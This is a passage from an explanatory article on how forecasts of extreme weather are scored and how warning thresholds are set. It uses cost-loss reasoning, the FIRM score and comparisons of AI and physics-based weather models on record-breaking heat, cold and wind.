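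Lerch and colleagues tested this with three forecasters on 10,000 simulated cases. The table shows each forecaster's average squared error, with outcomes measured in standard deviations.

| Forecaster | All cases | Highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the best use of the information available | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always forecasts the long-term average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Takes the best forecast and adds 2.5 | 6.96 | 1.61 |

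The exaggerator scores about ten times worse than the best forecaster over all cases, but better when only the extremes are counted. The same reversal occurred when the forecasters gave probabilities instead of single numbers. It disappears when the outcome is highly predictable, because the best forecaster then predicts most extremes, but tornadoes and flash floods are not that predictable.

A detection rate has the same fault, because it too leaves out every case without an event. Reviews of single disasters, such as those after the Texas Hill Country flood, also select their case by its outcome. They can establish who did not receive a message and why, but a developer who claims that a new model "would have caught" the flood has shown very little without the model's forecasts for ordinary nights. According to *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023), even grouping forecasts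 by what happened afterwards creates the bias.

The consequences for forecasters can be serious. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter over the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists three years later.

A reviewer who wants to focus on extremes can safely select cases by the forecast, such as every day when the model predicted more than 50 mm. Another method is a threshold-weighted score. On every day, including dry ones, it compares the forecast probability of exceeding each rainfall amount above 50 mm with whether the rain exceeded that amount. A forecaster who exaggerates is therefore penalised whenever the extreme doesn't occur. In the simulation, this score restored the correct ranking, with an average penalty of 0.018 for the best forecaster and 0.575 for the exaggerator. Allen, Bhend and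 colleagues (2022) recommend scores of this type for high-impact weather and apply them to Swiss heat forecasts in *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts*.

### Small errors of place and time

Averaging the error over all cases stops rewarding exaggerated forecasts, but averaging squared error can reward forecasts that understate extremes. Suppose a storm drops 40 mm of rain on town A and none on town B, a few miles away.

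| Forecast | Town A | Town B | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A storm of the right strength over the wrong town | 0 mm | 40 mm | 3,200 |
| No storm | 0 mm | 0 mm | 1,600 |
| A weak storm over both towns | 20 mm | 20 mm | 800 |

The misplaced storm counts as an error twice, once where the rain fell and once where it was forecast. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. If streets flood at 30 mm, only the forecast with the worst score would have alerted anybody. Timing errors are also counted twice, because when a storm arrives an hour later than forecast, the forecast is wrong for both hours. Yes-or-no scores have the same fault, since a warning for the neighbouring county adds a miss and a false alarm, while issuing no warning adds only a miss.

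Developers of global AI weather models have often trained them on squared error, so the double penalty affects the forecasts as well as their scores. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (Subich, Husain and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the correlation between predicted and real variations is 0.6, squared error is lowest when the forecast is smoothed until its variations are only 60% as strong as the real ones. A network trained this way therefore learns to understate a storm's strength more when the storm is harder to predict.

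The usual scores penalise position errors most heavily for small features. The formula in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) gives a 50 km error a penalty over a thousand times as large for a pattern about 200 km across as for an equally strong one that spans a fifth of the globe. A network can therefore place large weather systems well and still smooth out the thunderstorms inside them.

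Subich and colleagues changed the training penalty to count errors in strength and position separately, then retrained GraphCast, a global AI model from Google DeepMind. The size of the smallest features the model could realistically represent fell from about 1,250 km to 160 km, and its predictions of the strength of tropical cyclones and extreme surface winds improved. This suggests that the penalty caused much of the smoothing, rather than any inability of the network to produce sharp storms.

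Squared error is a reasonable measure for quantities that vary smoothly, such as air pressure, and for temperature on ordinary days, but it works badly for thunderstorms. According to a verification guide from CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre, a forecast that puts storms in slightly the wrong places would do badly on most standard measures but could be very valuable to someone writing a public forecast.

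Neighbourhood methods deal with this by giving credit for a storm forecast within a set distance of where it occurs. Bröcker, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of AI–based environmental forecasting systems*, suggest trying them on AI forecasts and call for guidance on how to allow for smoothing. The distance should depend on the decision. An error of 50 km is acceptable to a state official positioning rescue crews a day ahead, but too large for someone deciding whether to sound one town's sirens.

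### A near-perfect map without the dangerous storms

Munim (2025), in *Breaking the Statistical Similarity Trap in Extreme Convection Detection*, gives an example of how misleading average measures can be. The task was to estimate from coarse weather data what a satellite would see over Bangladesh and the northern Bay of Bengal. Very cold cloud tops are a sign of powerful storms, so Munim counted any pixel at or below 220 kelvin (−53 °C) as dangerous.

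One baseline fitted a separate linear regression for each pixel. Its maps had a correlation of 0.979 with the real ones and scored 0.968 on an index of image similarity, where 1 means identical. But its CSI for dangerous storms was zero, which means it placed no dangerous pixels correctly.

Smoothing, which Munim blames, is probably only part of the explanation. About a fifth of the pixels in the test scenes were dangerous, and a map that had smoothed all of them away would be unlikely to match the real one so closely. The predicted temperatures may also have been too warm throughout. Correlation ignores a constant error, so adding 40 degrees to every pixel of a perfect map would leave the correlation at 1 but remove most of the dangerous storms. Correlation and image similarity can show whether a map has the right overall pattern, but not whether its temperatures cross the level at which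 somebody has to act.

Munim concludes that developers should give priority to the CSI, and compares two neural networks on it.

| | Munim's network | Comparison network |
|---|---|---|
| CSI | 0.273 | 0.270 |
| Detection rate | 57% | 90% |
| Frequency bias | 2.52 | 6.72 |
| Heidke skill score | 0.148 | 0.047 |

The critical success index (CSI) is nearly the same for both networks, though the comparison network marks far more of the map as dangerous. Munim rightly treats this difference in frequency bias as decisive for emergency responders. The Heidke skill score, which measures improvement over chance, also differs between the two networks.

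However, neither CSI is impressive for this test. Munim scored only the 111 scenes in which dangerous cloud covered at least 1% of the area, and in those scenes it covered about 26% on average. A program that marked every pixel as dangerous would have had a CSI of about 0.26. Munim also presents results from the August 2023 floods in Chittagong, Bangladesh, as evidence that the network is ready for use. In one scene from the floods, its CSI was 0.82, but dangerous cloud covered 83% of the area, so marking every pixel as dangerous would have scored 0.83.

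## How should the warning threshold and the number of warnings be set?

Each of the usual scores has a built-in threshold that does not depend on how a miss or a false alarm affects the people who receive the warning. It makes more sense to start from those effects. The simplest case has one user, one hazard and one way of protecting against it.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a car dealer can move the stock under cover before a hailstorm. Overtime for the move costs $2,000 (*C*), and hail would do $20,000 of damage that the move prevents (*L*). If the probability of hail is *p*, the dealer compares two amounts:

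1. Moving the cars costs *C*, whether or not it hails.
2. Leaving them outside costs *p* × *L* on average.

Moving is cheaper when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, which gives the rule:

Act if *p* > *C* / *L*

The dealer should therefore act when the probability is above 10%. *L* includes only the damage that protection can prevent, so a late warning raises the threshold by reducing *L*. If there is time to move only half the cars but the overtime bill stays the same, *L* falls to $10,000 and the threshold doubles to 20%.

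Weather services often know more about which error people mind most than about dollar amounts, and the rule works in those terms too. A false alarm wastes *C*. A miss costs *L* − *C* more than a perfect forecast would have, because even with a perfect forecast the dealer pays for the move. The threshold is then:

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

For the dealer, this is 2,000 / (2,000 + 18,000), or 10% again. The two versions are easy to mix up. The threshold is 33% when the loss is three times the cost of protection, but 25% when a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm.

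Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, invent a river town that consults its residents and sets three thresholds this way.

| River rises above | Consequence | A miss compared with a false alarm | Threshold | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 metres | A causeway floods and traffic backs up | Equally bad | 50% | Yellow |
| 4 metres | The primary school closes | 3 times as bad | 25% | Orange |
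| 6 metres | Floodwater cuts off a third of the town | 4 times as bad | 20% | Red |

Setting lower probability thresholds for worse floods can make the warning level jump suddenly. Suppose the chance of exceeding 3 metres is 30%, of exceeding 4 metres 22%, and of exceeding 6 metres 19%. The town gets no warning, but if the last figure rises to 20%, it gets a red one. Partly for this reason, Taggart and colleagues had earlier advised against using different thresholds for the tiers of a single public warning. The town can defend the jump, but its officials should know about it before the first flood.

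### Relative economic value

Many people with different costs receive the same warning. Relative economic value measures how much a forecast is worth to each of them. It compares a person's total cost with the forecast to the cost of the better fixed policy (always protecting or never protecting) and the cost with a perfect forecast.

Relative economic value = (cost of fixed policy − cost with forecast) / (cost of fixed policy − cost with perfect forecast)

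A perfect forecast scores 1, a forecast no better than the fixed policy scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. The table applies this score to the invented service with 10,000 cases, 50 events and 100 warnings, of which 40 were hits. Each row represents a company that has a site in every county and loses $10,000 whenever an event strikes an unprotected site.

| Cost of protecting once | Better fixed policy | Cost of fixed policy | Cost when following the warnings | Cost with a perfect forecast | Relative economic value |
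|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | Never protect | $500,000 | $600,000 | $250,000 | −0.40 |
| $2,000 | Never protect | $500,000 | $300,000 | $100,000 | 0.50 |
| $100 | Never protect | $500,000 | $110,000 | $5,000 | 0.79 |
| $5 | Always protect | $50,000 | $100,500 | $250 | −1.02 |

No single set of yes-or-no warnings can serve all four companies. This service's warnings help the two in the middle and harm the other two. When the service issues a warning, the chance of an event is 40%, which is too low for a company that needs 50% before it acts. When there is no warning, the risk in any hour is still 10 in 9,900, or about 0.1%, which is too high to ignore for a company that should act at 0.05%.

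Probabilities can serve more users because each user applies a separate threshold. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) compares an AI ensemble with an AI system that gives a single forecast. For unusually warm conditions a day ahead, the single forecast had value for users with cost-loss ratios between 0.06 and 0.56, while the ensemble had value for those with ratios between 0.01 and 0.71.

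Even good ensembles seem to be of little use to people who would act on a very small chance of severe weather. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) reports that AI models struggled to provide value for rain and wind at cost-loss ratios below 0.01. A hospital that could lose patients but can protect them at low cost might well have a ratio that low.

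Published value curves also tend to overstate a forecast's value. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), which covers six-hour forecasts of extreme rain, tries every available threshold for each cost-loss ratio and reports the best result. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) uses the same method but notes that it gives the forecast's potential value, not the value a user would get from a threshold chosen in advance. The two can differ widely if the probabilities are poorly calibrated.

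### A score with a fixed threshold

Taggart and colleagues built the cost-loss rule into a score called FIRM (fixed risk multicategorical). A service first decides how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If a miss is three times as bad, each miss adds a penalty of 0.75 and each false alarm adds 0.25, while correct forecasts add nothing. When the probability of the event is *p*, the expected penalty is 0.25 × (1 − *p*) for warning and 0.75 × *p* for not warning. The two are equal at 25%, so warning above 25% gives the best expected score. This threshold doesn't depend on the forecaster's skill, unlike the one implied by the CSI.

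The researchers tested the score on daily rainfall forecasts for 110 places in New South Wales, Australia, over two years from April 2019. They compared the Bureau of Meteorology's official forecast, which meteorologists edit by hand, with an automated forecast combining several models. Both gave probabilities a day ahead, and the researchers counted a warning whenever the probability of heavy rain passed 25%. They used two rainfall levels, 50 mm and 100 mm, and weighted errors at 100 mm four times as heavily as errors at 50 mm.

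| | Official forecast | Automated forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Hits at 50 mm or more | 346 | 228 |
| Misses | 178 | 296 |
| False alarms | 531 | 205 |
| Detection rate | 66% | 44% |
| False alarm ratio | 61% | 47% |
| Penalty at 50 mm | 266 | 273 |
| Penalty at 100 mm, times four | 301 | 282 |
| Total penalty | 567 | 555 |
| Average over 78,713 forecasts | 0.0072 | 0.0071 |

The official penalty at 50 mm, for instance, is 178 × 0.75 + 531 × 0.25 = 266. (These results follow from the paper's table of counts. The averages printed in its text are slightly higher.)

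The two forecasts had almost the same score but very different mixes of errors. Misses made up 87% of the automated forecast's penalty and 49% of the official one's. The difference in total score was not statistically significant. The two years also provided less evidence than the number of forecasts suggests, because the systems' average scores differed on only 32 of the 731 days.

The near-tie also depends on how much worse a miss is taken to be than a false alarm. At 50 mm, the official forecast's warnings do better if a miss is more than about 2.8 times as bad, and the automated forecast's do better below that. At 100 mm the dividing line is 3.5, so at a ratio of three the official warnings do better at 50 mm and the automated ones do better at 100 mm. For an emergency manager who considers a miss ten times as bad, the official warnings are clearly better, but that manager should use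 a threshold of about 9%, which would change the counts of misses and false alarms for both systems.

### What recalibration changed

The 25% rule assumes that when a forecast gives a 25% chance of heavy rain, heavy rain follows 25% of the time. To test this, Taggart and colleagues kept the penalties the same but varied the forecast probability above which each system warned. The official forecast scored best with a threshold of 34%, and the automated one with a threshold of 16%. The official forecast's probabilities of heavy rain were therefore too high, and the automated forecast's were too low.

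With these corrections, the official forecast's score improved by 7% and the automated forecast's by 3%, which put the official forecast slightly ahead. The ranking of the two systems therefore depended on an easily corrected error. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) likewise attributes most ranking differences between weather models to miscalibration. A service choosing between two systems should recalibrate both before comparing them, or it may reject the one with more useful information.

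The reported gains are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the corrected thresholds and measured the improvement on the same two years of data. A service should fit the correction on some years and test it on others. Correcting the probabilities themselves is also better than moving one threshold, because it helps users with other thresholds too.

### Matching the number of warnings to the number of events

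Without estimates of how serious misses and false alarms are, a service might aim to issue as many warnings as there are events. Misses and false alarms would then be equal in number, even if one is much worse than the other.

Suppose a well-calibrated system gives 20 storms an 80% chance of severe weather, 30 storms a 40% chance, 140 storms a 10% chance and 800 storms a 1% chance. On average, 16, 12, 14 and 8 storms in these groups turn severe, or 50 in total. The last three columns below show the weighted total of errors, with each false alarm counted as 1.

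| Warn above | Warnings | Misses | False alarms | If a miss costs 1 | If a miss costs 3 | If a miss costs 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 34 | 4 | 38 | 106 | 650 |
| 25% | 50 | 22 | 22 | 44 | 88 | 440 |
| 5% | 190 | 8 | 148 | 156 | 172 | 300 |

A threshold of 25% gives 50 warnings for 50 events, but it is best only for the user in the middle. One of the other two users does better with 20 warnings, and the other with 190.

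The table also shows that a service's past errors are a poor guide to its priorities. A threshold of 25% treats a miss as three times worse than a false alarm, but someone who saw 22 of each might conclude that the service considers them equally bad. Taggart and colleagues found the same problem in simulations. Even a perfectly calibrated system that warns above 50%, and so treats the two errors as equally bad, will usually have more misses than false alarms when events are rare.

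### What area, period and severity a probability covers

Users need to know what event a probability refers to in order to interpret a warning threshold. *Radar Maxima* (Hess, 2025) reports how often heavy rain fell in Germany over 14 years. At a single rain gauge, more than 25 mm fell in an hour about once every 4.34 years. Radar showed that amount over at least 1% of the area within 40 km of a gauge about once every 4.25 months, or 12 times as often. If the rain has to cover 5% of that area, the interval rises to 4.27 years.

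A 30% chance of such rain within 40 km might therefore mean only a 2% or 3% chance at a given underpass. An official positioning pumps for the whole area can use the 30% figure, but somebody deciding whether to close the underpass needs the probability at that location.

Forecasters don't agree on one best radius. In a testbed exercise described in *Feedback on Machine-Learning-Based Spatial Severe Weather Probabilities* (Loken, Clark and colleagues, 2024), participants compared radii from 7.5 to 39 km. They tended to prefer 15 and 30 km, with smaller radii when the storms' positions were more certain. Many also wanted higher probabilities, which a larger radius would produce without adding information about the storm.

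The period a probability covers matters just as much. A 5% chance in each of six hours gives about a 26% chance over the whole period if the hours are independent. In the automated tornado guidance that Calhoun and colleagues describe, the probability along a storm's projected path falls linearly to zero over 30 minutes. The developers built in this decline regardless of whether a particular storm is weakening. If the tornado probability is 60% now, a town 20 minutes down the path gets 20%. An emergency manager there who acts at 25% would have to wait until the storm was closer, even if it seemed likely to last.

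Severity categories can mislead in a similar way when a service checks each one separately. Taggart and Wilke compare two forecasts for a service that warns at a 10% chance. The first gives a 9% chance each of moderate, severe and extreme rain, and the second gives an 11% chance of moderate rain and no chance of severe or extreme rain. Only the second leads to a warning, although the first gives a 27% chance of at least moderate rain. The service can avoid this problem by defining each category as "this severe or worse".

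### When only 30 responses are affordable

The cost-loss rule assumes that a user can act every time the probability is high enough, but a county with a few crews and a fixed overtime budget often can't. Suppose the county can pay for 30 responses in a season with 20 damaging storms and has to choose between two warning systems.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 120 | 28 |
| Storms caught | 18 | 14 |
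| Detection rate | 90% | 70% |
| False alarm ratio | 85% | 50% |
| Storms met with 30 responses | 4.5 on average | 14 |

System A has the higher detection rate, but the county can respond to only 30 of its 120 alarms and can't tell which are more likely to be correct. If it chooses 30 at random, it will respond to an average of 30 × 18 / 120 = 4.5 storms. With system B, it can respond to all 28 alarms and reach 14 storms.

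Ranking system A's alarms by probability could reverse this result. If 15 of its 18 storms were among the top 30 alarms, the county would respond to 15 storms and should choose A. If only ten were, B would still be better. A user should ask the developer how many events are among the highest-ranked alarms, counting only as many alarms as the user can answer.

In practice, alarms arrive one at a time and nobody knows in April how the season will rank. The county needs a threshold, which it can set from past seasons:

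1. Run the system on several complete past seasons, including the quiet days.
2. Find the probability that alarms exceeded 30 times a season on average.
3. Compare this with the cost-loss ratio and use whichever is higher.
4. Check the busiest season and the busiest day, and keep some responses in reserve.

Suppose the second step gives 35%. If the cost-loss ratio is 10%, the budget is the limit, and the county would answer alarms between 10% and 35% if it had the money. The number of those alarms is useful in a budget meeting. If the ratio is 50%, the county should not answer alarms below 50%, even though this leaves some of its responses unused. The fourth step matters because severe storms come in clusters. A county with four crews may be able to handle an average of 30 alarms a season but not 12 in one afternoon.

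Hospitals have the same difficulty with automated alerts about patients. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* describes a programme that shows clinicians, for each of several thresholds, the number of alerts, the share that are correct and the share of cases caught. The clinicians then choose a threshold. *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models* bases its threshold on the share of patients for whom staff want an alert. A forecast office could give emergency managers a similar table comparing warning thresholds for their own county.

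A fixed budget of responses also makes the right threshold change during the season. Suppose a county has one response left and two days to go. The chance of a damaging storm is 30% today, and tomorrow's forecast is equally likely to be 10% or 60%. A response saved for tomorrow has an average 35% chance of coinciding with a damaging storm, so the county should wait, even if a 30% chance would have justified a response earlier in the season.

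*Optimizing Heat Alert Issuance with Reinforcement Learning*, by Considine, Nethery and colleagues, uses trial and error to learn such policies for public heat alerts. *Rule-Bottleneck Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same problem as a test case, in which no further alerts can go out once the season's budget is used up. That limit is harder to justify for a public warning than for a crew. Overtime money does run out, but the limit on alerts stands in for the public's patience, and the evidence on false alarms is too mixed to show when patience runs out. For tornadoes, withholding a warning in September because the service had issued too many in May would be indefensible.

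### The thresholds forecasters use

Forecasters in recent NOAA testbed experiments did not calculate cost-loss ratios, but ratios can be inferred from their choices. The first two columns below come from Calhoun and colleagues, and the last is calculated by inverting the cost-loss rule.

| Message | Usual probability | How many times as bad as a false alarm a miss would have to be |
|---|---|---|
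| Early message about a possible tornado | 10–40% | 9 to 1.5 |
| Tornado warning | 25–60% | 3 to 0.7 |
| Early message about other severe weather | 20–50% | 4 to 1 |
| Severe thunderstorm warning | 40–75% | 1.5 to 0.3 |

Calhoun and colleagues suggest that the thresholds are lower for tornadoes because forecasters are less willing to miss one. That is sensible, but the upper ends of the ranges are odd. Taken literally, waiting for a 60% probability before issuing a tornado warning implies that a false alarm is worse than a missed tornado, which few people would accept.

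Two facts explain this better. The automated tornado probabilities were too high, so tornadoes occurred less than 60% of the time when the stated probability was 60%. Forecasters can also wait a few minutes for another radar scan, an option that the simple rule leaves out. Waiting is worthwhile if the next scan is likely to show whether a warning is needed and a shorter lead time does little harm. It isn't worthwhile when a hospital needs 20 minutes to move its patients.

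After 2011, forecasters issued fewer tornado warnings and avoided about six false alarms for each additional tornado they missed. That trade-off made sense only if a miss is less than about six times as bad as a false alarm. The warnings they stopped issuing had about a 14% chance of being right, so before 2012 forecasters were probably often issuing warnings when the real probability of a tornado was well below 25%.

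In testbed trials up to 2017, the threshold for severe thunderstorm warnings ranged from 50% to 95%. Some of this spread reflects real differences between storms, but some probably comes from differences between forecasters. The proposed warning recommender could narrow the range. However, its default threshold is based on the probabilities at which the guidance had its best CSI, so it doesn't account for the consequences of missed storms and false alarms. Each forecaster could also adjust the default, so two people on consecutive shifts could apply different thresholds to the same county. An office would do better to agree on a default with its emergency managers and record the reasons for departing from it.

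### Thresholds at longer lead times

A service may want to be more certain before it warns early, because it might have to withdraw the warning. Taggart and colleagues tested this on the New South Wales rainfall forecasts. They kept the threshold for warnings a day ahead at 25%, and assumed that withdrawing a warning issued two days ahead was 15 times as bad as having waited until the day before. The best threshold two days ahead was then 35% for the automated forecast and 40% for the official one. The factor of 15 was illustrative, and a smaller penalty would have given lower thresholds.

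However, a lower threshold can make sense when acting is cheap and easy to reverse. For example, an emergency manager can reasonably change a staff roster three days ahead at a 10% probability. This fits the testbeds, where forecasters sent early messages at lower probabilities than warnings. The two arguments are compatible if officials receive low probabilities early and privately, while formal public warnings at the same lead time require more confidence.

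Taggart and Wilke put this into practice by varying the available warning colours with lead time. In their test on rainfall from Tropical Cyclone Jasper, which struck Queensland in December 2023, warnings issued two days ahead could be no higher than yellow. Orange and red became available the next day.

They also suggest a lower threshold for cancelling a warning than for issuing one. If the probability goes from 24% to 27%, then 23%, then 26%, a service with a single threshold of 25% issues a warning, cancels it and issues it again. If it cancels only below 15%, it issues one warning and leaves it in force.

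### The case against cost-loss reasoning for public warnings

The car dealer knows and bears both costs. A public warning reaches people in mobile homes, people in basements and people driving through, and no single ratio of the two costs suits them all. Taggart and colleagues accept that a warning service cannot maximise the benefit to everyone in such a varied group.

Publishing probabilities only partly solves the problem of setting a threshold. Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Credible Forecast Guidance in a Cost-Loss Game*, note that in earlier experiments probabilities improved people's decisions, but by less than they could have. Few people will work out a cost-loss ratio with a storm approaching, so the public needs a default threshold. Users with unusual needs, such as hospitals and event organisers, can set their own if they also get the probabilities.

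Another objection is that the simple rule assumes people respond to every warning equally, however many false alarms they have had. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, drop this assumption and let the share of people who comply depend on the threshold, because a lower threshold brings more false alarms.

The earlier table of storms shows how much this could matter. For the user to whom a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, protection costs 1 and prevents a loss of 20. With full compliance, warning above 5% saves 42 × 20 − 190 = 650, and warning above 25% saves 28 × 20 − 50 = 510. The lower threshold saves more, but its false alarm ratio is 78%, compared with 44% for the higher one. If 80% of people comply at the higher threshold, at least 63% must comply at the lower one for it to remain better.

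The evidence on crying wolf doesn't show which side of that line a real population would fall on. If compliance fell at the rate Trainor and colleagues found for taking any protective action, it would drop from 80% to about 67%, and the lower threshold would still be slightly better. At the steeper rate they found for taking shelter, it would drop to about 43%, and the higher threshold would be much better. Lim and colleagues found no such effect. The objection is therefore a good reason to test how people respond to a new threshold, but it does not show that thresholds should be higher than the simple rule gives. It is also compatible with cost-loss reasoning, since Roulston and Smith's model is itself a cost-loss model with one more term.

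A community can apply the rule by saying that a miss is, for example, ten times as bad as a false alarm. It doesn't have to put a price on a life, which many people dislike doing. Every warning threshold implies such a ratio, even if the service never states one. A service that warns at 25% is acting as if a miss were three times as bad as a false alarm, and people can challenge that ratio only if someone has stated it.

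The ratio does not have to be exact. Taggart and Wilke simulated a million days of heat forecasts for a service with warning thresholds of 10%, 30% and 50%. A forecaster who used the correct thresholds had an average penalty of 0.066. Two others had the same information but used thresholds that were 5 to 10 percentage points too low or 10 points too high, and their penalties were about 5% larger. A forecaster who used the correct thresholds but had only seasonal information had a penalty of 0.188, nearly three times as large as the first forecaster's. A service that agrees on a rough ratio and then works on its forecasts will therefore lose little. An error much larger than 10 points, such as warning at 60% when the correct threshold is 10%, could increase the penalty far more.

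## Can global AI weather models be trusted on extremes?

Forecasters increasingly consult global AI weather models for decisions made days ahead, such as changing rosters or opening cooling centres. These models now match or beat physics-based ones on errors averaged over the whole globe and every kind of weather. But emergency managers care more about the few days of extreme weather, and researchers have drawn opposite conclusions about how well the AI models forecast those days.

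On present evidence, the best AI models forecast extreme heat several days ahead at least as well as physics-based models, if they give probabilities and not just a single value. They do worse on the strongest winds, and results for extreme rain are mixed.

### The dispute over record-breaking weather

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast, with three AI models: GraphCast, Pangu-Weather (Huawei) and FuXi (Fudan University). For each place and calendar month, the researchers found the highest and lowest temperatures and the highest wind speed between 1979 and 2017, then looked for values in 2018 and 2020 that broke these records. In 2020 alone, they counted 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land. Each record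 is for one grid square at one time, so a single heat wave can produce many.

Most of the AI models had smaller errors than HRES across all the weather of 2020. For record-breaking events, however, HRES had smaller errors at nearly every lead time, especially short ones. The AI models predicted too few records, and their forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold records. These temperature errors were larger when the old record was broken by a wider margin. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the networks cannot extrapolate well beyond the weather in their training data, whereas the equations in a physics-based model are not limited to the range of past weather.

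Other experiments have given mixed results. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 73 papers, including one in which researchers removed strong tropical cyclones from an AI model's training data. The model then struggled to predict Category 5 storms. But GraphCast and ECMWF's AI model, AIFS, predicted the 2024 Dubai rainfall up to eight days ahead, even though the rainfall was roughly twice the regional maximum in the training data. The models had probably learned from similar storms in other parts of the world, so a local record may still have precedents in a global model's training data.

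Olivetti and Messori (2024), in *Do data-driven models beat numerical models in forecasting weather extremes?*, had reached a more favourable view of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. They too scored forecasts only where an extreme occurred, but they studied the most extreme 5% of heat and wind. The AI models did slightly better than HRES on these events, and did best in the tropics and at lead times under about a week. Both teams selected cases by their outcome, so that choice cannot explain why they disagree. The rarity of the events might explain it, because four decades of local data contain many days in the hottest 5% but no precedent for a record.

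Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, measured how much information a forecast contains after correcting its systematic errors. At each place, they replaced every forecast value with a range of outcomes fitted to similar forecasts. For example, if a model's forecasts of 38 °C usually preceded 41 °C, a forecast of 38 °C would become a prediction of about 41 °C. They tested forecasts from 702 start times in 2020 and included air pressure and daily rainfall as well as temperature and wind. After correction, GraphCast beat HRES for every variable, type of monthly record and lead time.

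This result describes what the forecasts could achieve, because the researchers fitted the corrections to the same year they scored. When they fitted the corrections for Pangu-Weather and HRES to earlier years, the ranking mostly held for the most extreme 1% of values, but the corrections generally worked less well for rarer events.

### Three scores for the same forecasts

Tobias Biegert and Zhongwei Zhang, who had led the two opposing studies, then worked with Sam Allen and Sebastian Lerch on *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* They compared HRES with Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Microsoft's Aurora, using forecasts for one to ten days ahead from 708 start times in 2022. All four models started from ECMWF's analysis, its best estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, and the researchers checked the forecasts against the same analysis. They again looked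 at monthly records over land.

| Score | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error on observed records | Errors only when a record occurred | HRES generally best |
| Threshold-weighted squared error | Errors beyond the record level, in all cases | HRES worst at longer lead times, Aurora generally best |
| Potential score | Information left after correcting systematic errors | No consistent winner; Aurora and GraphCast ahead on cold records at longer lead times |

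The first score ignores false alarms, so it favours models that predict extremes often (the forecaster's dilemma). The second has the opposite bias and favours models that predict them rarely. If the record is 40 °C, a miss (38 °C forecast, 42 °C observed) adds 4 to the second score, but a false alarm (42 °C forecast, 38 °C observed) adds 12. Few emergency managers would consider a false alarm three times as bad as a miss of the same size.

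The next table converts the paper's miss rates and false alarm ratios into hits and false alarms per 100 records that occurred. Misses are 100 minus the hits.

| Model | Heat: hits | Heat: false alarms | Cold: hits | Cold: false alarms | Wind: hits | Wind: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 53 | 99 | 51 | 43 | 38 | 62 |
| GraphCast | 30 | 30 | 30 | 18 | 9 | 19 |
| Aurora | 27 | 11 | 35 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
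| Pangu-Weather | 18 | 18 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 14 |

HRES caught far more records than any AI model but raised nearly two false alarms for each heat record it caught. Aurora missed about three-quarters of the heat records, but most of its predictions of a record were right. False alarms made up 65–86% of the HRES penalty under the threshold-weighted score. Misses made up most of the penalty for Aurora and Pangu-Weather, while GraphCast's penalty was split more evenly between misses and false alarms.

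Which model is more useful depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. For heat, following HRES instead of Aurora would avoid 26 misses but add 88 false alarms, which is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm. For cold and wind, the threshold is about 2. A cost-loss study in Messori and colleagues' review found a similar pattern for HRES and AIFS, with HRES more valuable where protection is cheap relative to the loss, and AIFS where it is expensive.

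The researchers also split the threshold-weighted score into calibration and discrimination. All four models discriminated about equally well, though Pangu-Weather was consistently the weakest. Calibration differed much more, and HRES's calibration worsened sharply with lead time. Recalibration, which changed the ranking of the New South Wales rainfall forecasts, could therefore remove much of the difference between the models.

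This conclusion has limits. The definition of calibration suits models that predict an average, which HRES is not designed to do. The analysis used as the truth comes from ECMWF's own physics-based system, so it probably favours HRES slightly. HRES predicted too many heat records when only land was counted, but with oceans and Antarctica included, it predicted 36 for every 100 that occurred.

### What training on average error does

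A model that misses extremes and a model that raises false alarms may contain the same information. In an invented example, 100 similar days each have a 20% chance of 100 km/h winds and an 80% chance of 40 km/h winds. A network trained to minimise squared error will predict the average, 52 km/h, every day. One trained to minimise absolute error will predict the median, 40 km/h. Neither forecast reaches a warning level of 90 km/h, so either network misses all 20 storms and raises no false alarms.

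A single run of a physics-based model shows one possible course of the weather. Suppose it predicts winds of 100 km/h on 20 of the 100 days, but identifies the stormy days no better than chance. On average, it will have 4 hits, 16 misses and 16 false alarms. Its forecasts are more extreme than the network's, but they give no more information about which days are dangerous.

The average also gets smoother with lead time because a storm's possible positions spread out. A week ahead, they may cover several hundred kilometres, so the average is a broad area of moderate wind.

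*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) argues that the growing errors in Zhang's study do not show that AI models are unable to extrapolate, because smoothing can also make underestimates grow with the extremity of the event. Suppose a day is equally likely to reach 38, 40 or 42 °C, so the best average forecast is 40 °C. On days that exceed 39 °C, this forecast is too low by 1 °C on average, and on days that exceed 41 °C it is too low by 2 °C.

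Zhang and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. HRES still did better when they selected cases by the forecast instead of the outcome. It also had fewer false alarms than GraphCast at any given detection rate, which smoothing alone does not easily explain. But in that comparison they checked GraphCast against one reconstruction of the weather and HRES against another, so the two models were scored against different lists of records.

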